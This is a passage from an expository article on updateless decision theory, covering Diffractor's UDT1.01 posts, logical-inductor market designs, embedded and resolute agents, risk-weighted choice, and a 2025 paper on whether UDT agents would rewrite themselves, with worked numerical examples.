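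The rule can also get stuck in a local optimum, as UDT1 can. In the $10 and $20 example, an agent with a low enough estimate of y still asks for $10. Diffractor accepts this risk and hopes that local optima will usually be good when there are very many decisions to adjust.

*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, the fourth post, explains how the full version calculates the change in expected utility. It adds up four kinds of effect and takes its beliefs about them from different stages of the agent's history:

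| Effect | Beliefs used |
|---|---|
| Causal: on the agent's future | its present beliefs |
| Retrocausal: on its past, through a prediction of the action | its beliefs at the point affected |
| Acausal: on branches it is not in | its latest beliefs from before it knew which branch it was in |
| Correction: for the special power of early commitments, which the later agent would overlook | its earlier beliefs |

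In counterfactual mugging, the loss of $100 is a causal effect of paying, and the prize on heads is an acausal one. The agent values the prize using its beliefs from just before the toss, when heads had a probability of 0.5. It doesn't use the beliefs of its counterpart in the other branch, partly because there may be no fact about what the agent would believe if, for example, the digits of pi were different.

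The same post draws on a rule from Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent judges each policy by its worst result across a set of environments. Suppose two environments are possible, and a fair coin has landed tails. The agent can buy or pass:

| | Heads | Tails, buy | Tails, pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 10 | −4 | 0 |
| Environment 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Before the toss, planning to buy is worth 3 in either environment, while planning to pass is worth 5 in environment 1 and 0 in environment 2. Buying is better because its worst result is 3, while the worst result of passing is 0. An agent that forgets about heads compares −4 with 0 and passes. Under Kosoy's rule, the agent keeps two extra numbers for each environment, the probability of reaching its situation and the expected utility from not reaching it, so it still compares 3 with 0 and buys.

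Diffractor reports a proof that, at any history and for any mixture of algorithms the agent uses there, the agent estimates that adding a little UDT1.01 is at least as good as adding a little of any other algorithm. The proof requires assumptions that Diffractor calls "concerningly strong". The series' index announces ten posts, with the algorithm in the eighth, but lists only five. These five describe the algorithm and the result without a full derivation.

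### Early beliefs about later questions

UDT1.01 requires an agent's early beliefs about situations the agent hadn't yet considered. A standard logical inductor can't supply them on request, because it sets a limited number of prices all at once and each price can depend on the others.

*UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* redesigns the market as a hotel with infinitely many floors, where floor k holds the sentences of length k. Traders carry their money up from the ground floor. They may base a bet only on prices from the same or lower floors and the same or earlier days. Each price then depends on finitely many others, so the agent can calculate afterwards what price its early market would have given a new sentence.

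The early market may spend time on a question in proportion to the question's length. If Omega bases a counterfactual mugging on whether the trillionth digit of pi is even, the market doesn't have enough time to find out, so the agent pays. If Omega asks whether 206,892,346 is even, the agent sees the answer at once and keeps its money. A commenter objected that what matters is whether Omega had already done the calculation, not how difficult it is. That is a good reason to distrust a real offer, but in the puzzle Omega didn't know the answer, and the agent still needs a rule for which facts to set aside.

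Diffractor couldn't connect this market to UDT1.01. The argument that an agent would want to adopt UDT1.01 relies on traders looking at complicated sentences about the future before they bet on simple ones about the present, and the hotel's rules forbid this. Traders can also claim that an action has a large influence while risking only a fraction of a cent, and such claims could lock in bad decisions. An auction might prevent this by making traders pay up front for every claim, but nobody has worked out the details. Diffractor believes, without proof, that for any constant c the prices on day n will eventually be reliable for sentences up to length c × n. Early beliefs about much longer sentences will be worthless.

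### Embedded, resolute and updateless agents

Other recent work specifies agents that resemble UDT agents but do update. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defines an agent with beliefs about whole universes, each of which predicts the agent's actions as well as its observations. If w(λ) is the agent's current probability for universe λ, considering an action a changes it to

w(λ | a) ∝ w(λ) × λ(a)

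where λ(a) is the probability that λ gives to the agent taking a. Suppose there are two equally likely universes. In one, the agent and its opponent in a prisoner's dilemma each cooperate with probability 0.9, and in the other, each does so with probability 0.1. If the agent considers cooperating, the probability that its opponent cooperates rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it considers defecting, the probability falls to 0.18. With the usual payoffs, cooperating is worth 2.46 and defecting 1.72, so the agent cooperates.

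*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines variants of AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment. Some variants use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The paper does not cover updateless decision theory.

An updateless agent is also easy to confuse with a resolute one. A naive agent chooses afresh whenever it learns something, even if that means abandoning an earlier plan. A resolute agent sticks to its earlier plan. An updateless agent follows the policy that is best according to its prior, even if it never made a plan. It therefore pays even if Omega appears without warning, when a resolute agent would have no plan to keep.

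Not updating doesn't determine how an agent should weigh risk, either. Suppose Omega's prize is only $200. A policy of paying $100 on tails has an expected value of $50, so a UDT agent that values money linearly pays. Under the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, an agent may value a gamble by starting with its worst result and adding the extra gain from the better result, multiplied by the square of that result's probability. Paying is then worth −$100 + 0.5² × $300 = −$25, while refusing is worth $0, so an updateless agent that weighs risk this way refuses.

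### Whether a UDT agent would rewrite itself

A UDT agent should have no use for binding commitments, because it already does what it would have wanted to commit to. Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport tried to prove this in *Understanding Trust* (March 2025). They define the two main versions by conditioning, as Dai preferred:

UDT1: on observation o, take the action a that maximises E[ u | I take a on o ]

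UDT1.1: adopt the policy π that maximises E[ u | my policy is π ]

Both expected values use the agent's prior. Some actions modify the agent by forcing particular entries in its policy. The effective policy is one that produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification.

If utility depends only on the effective policy, UDT1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification, because the corresponding effective policy has the same utility. Demski and his co-authors find this unsatisfying. UDT1.1 chooses its whole policy in a single calculation, so the agent never has to trust a later choice that it can't predict.

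UDT1 does have to trust its other choices, and if it coordinates them badly, it may prefer to turn itself into UDT1.1. The paper proves that UDT1 won't strictly prefer to modify itself, but only under a longer list of assumptions. For example, each modification may change only one entry, and the agent must know that it follows UDT1 and expect no coordination failures. It must also value its own future choice at least as highly as if it already knew the best choice. The paper compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

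These theorems don't yet cover logical uncertainty, where the prior is the early state of a logical inductor and may be almost arbitrary. An agent with such a prior should use what it learns later unless it has a reason not to. The paper illustrates this with a coin whose bias is unknown. The agent sees some practice tosses, and then Omega asks for $10 if the coin lands heads and pays $100 on tails to an agent that would have paid. There are two versions:

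- Omega predicts what the agent would do after the same practice tosses. The agent should pay if, given those tosses, the probability of heads is below 10/11.
- Omega averages its prediction over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen. The agent should pay whatever it saw.

The agent should therefore use the evidence exactly when Omega's prediction takes it into account.

Applying this to mathematics requires defining what an agent observes when it only thinks. Demski and his co-authors propose using the agent's entire belief state, so that a policy maps belief states to actions. But a sentence that lists all of a logical inductor's current prices is far longer than any sentence it has priced. Sam Eisenstat's unpublished "Bayesian logical induction" adds constraints on beliefs about such long sentences, so that price changes can again be treated as ordinary updates. The paper conjectures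 that UDT1 would work in this setting with some further constraints. For example, the expected value of a sum must equal the sum of the expected values, and confidence in a general claim must carry over to its instances.
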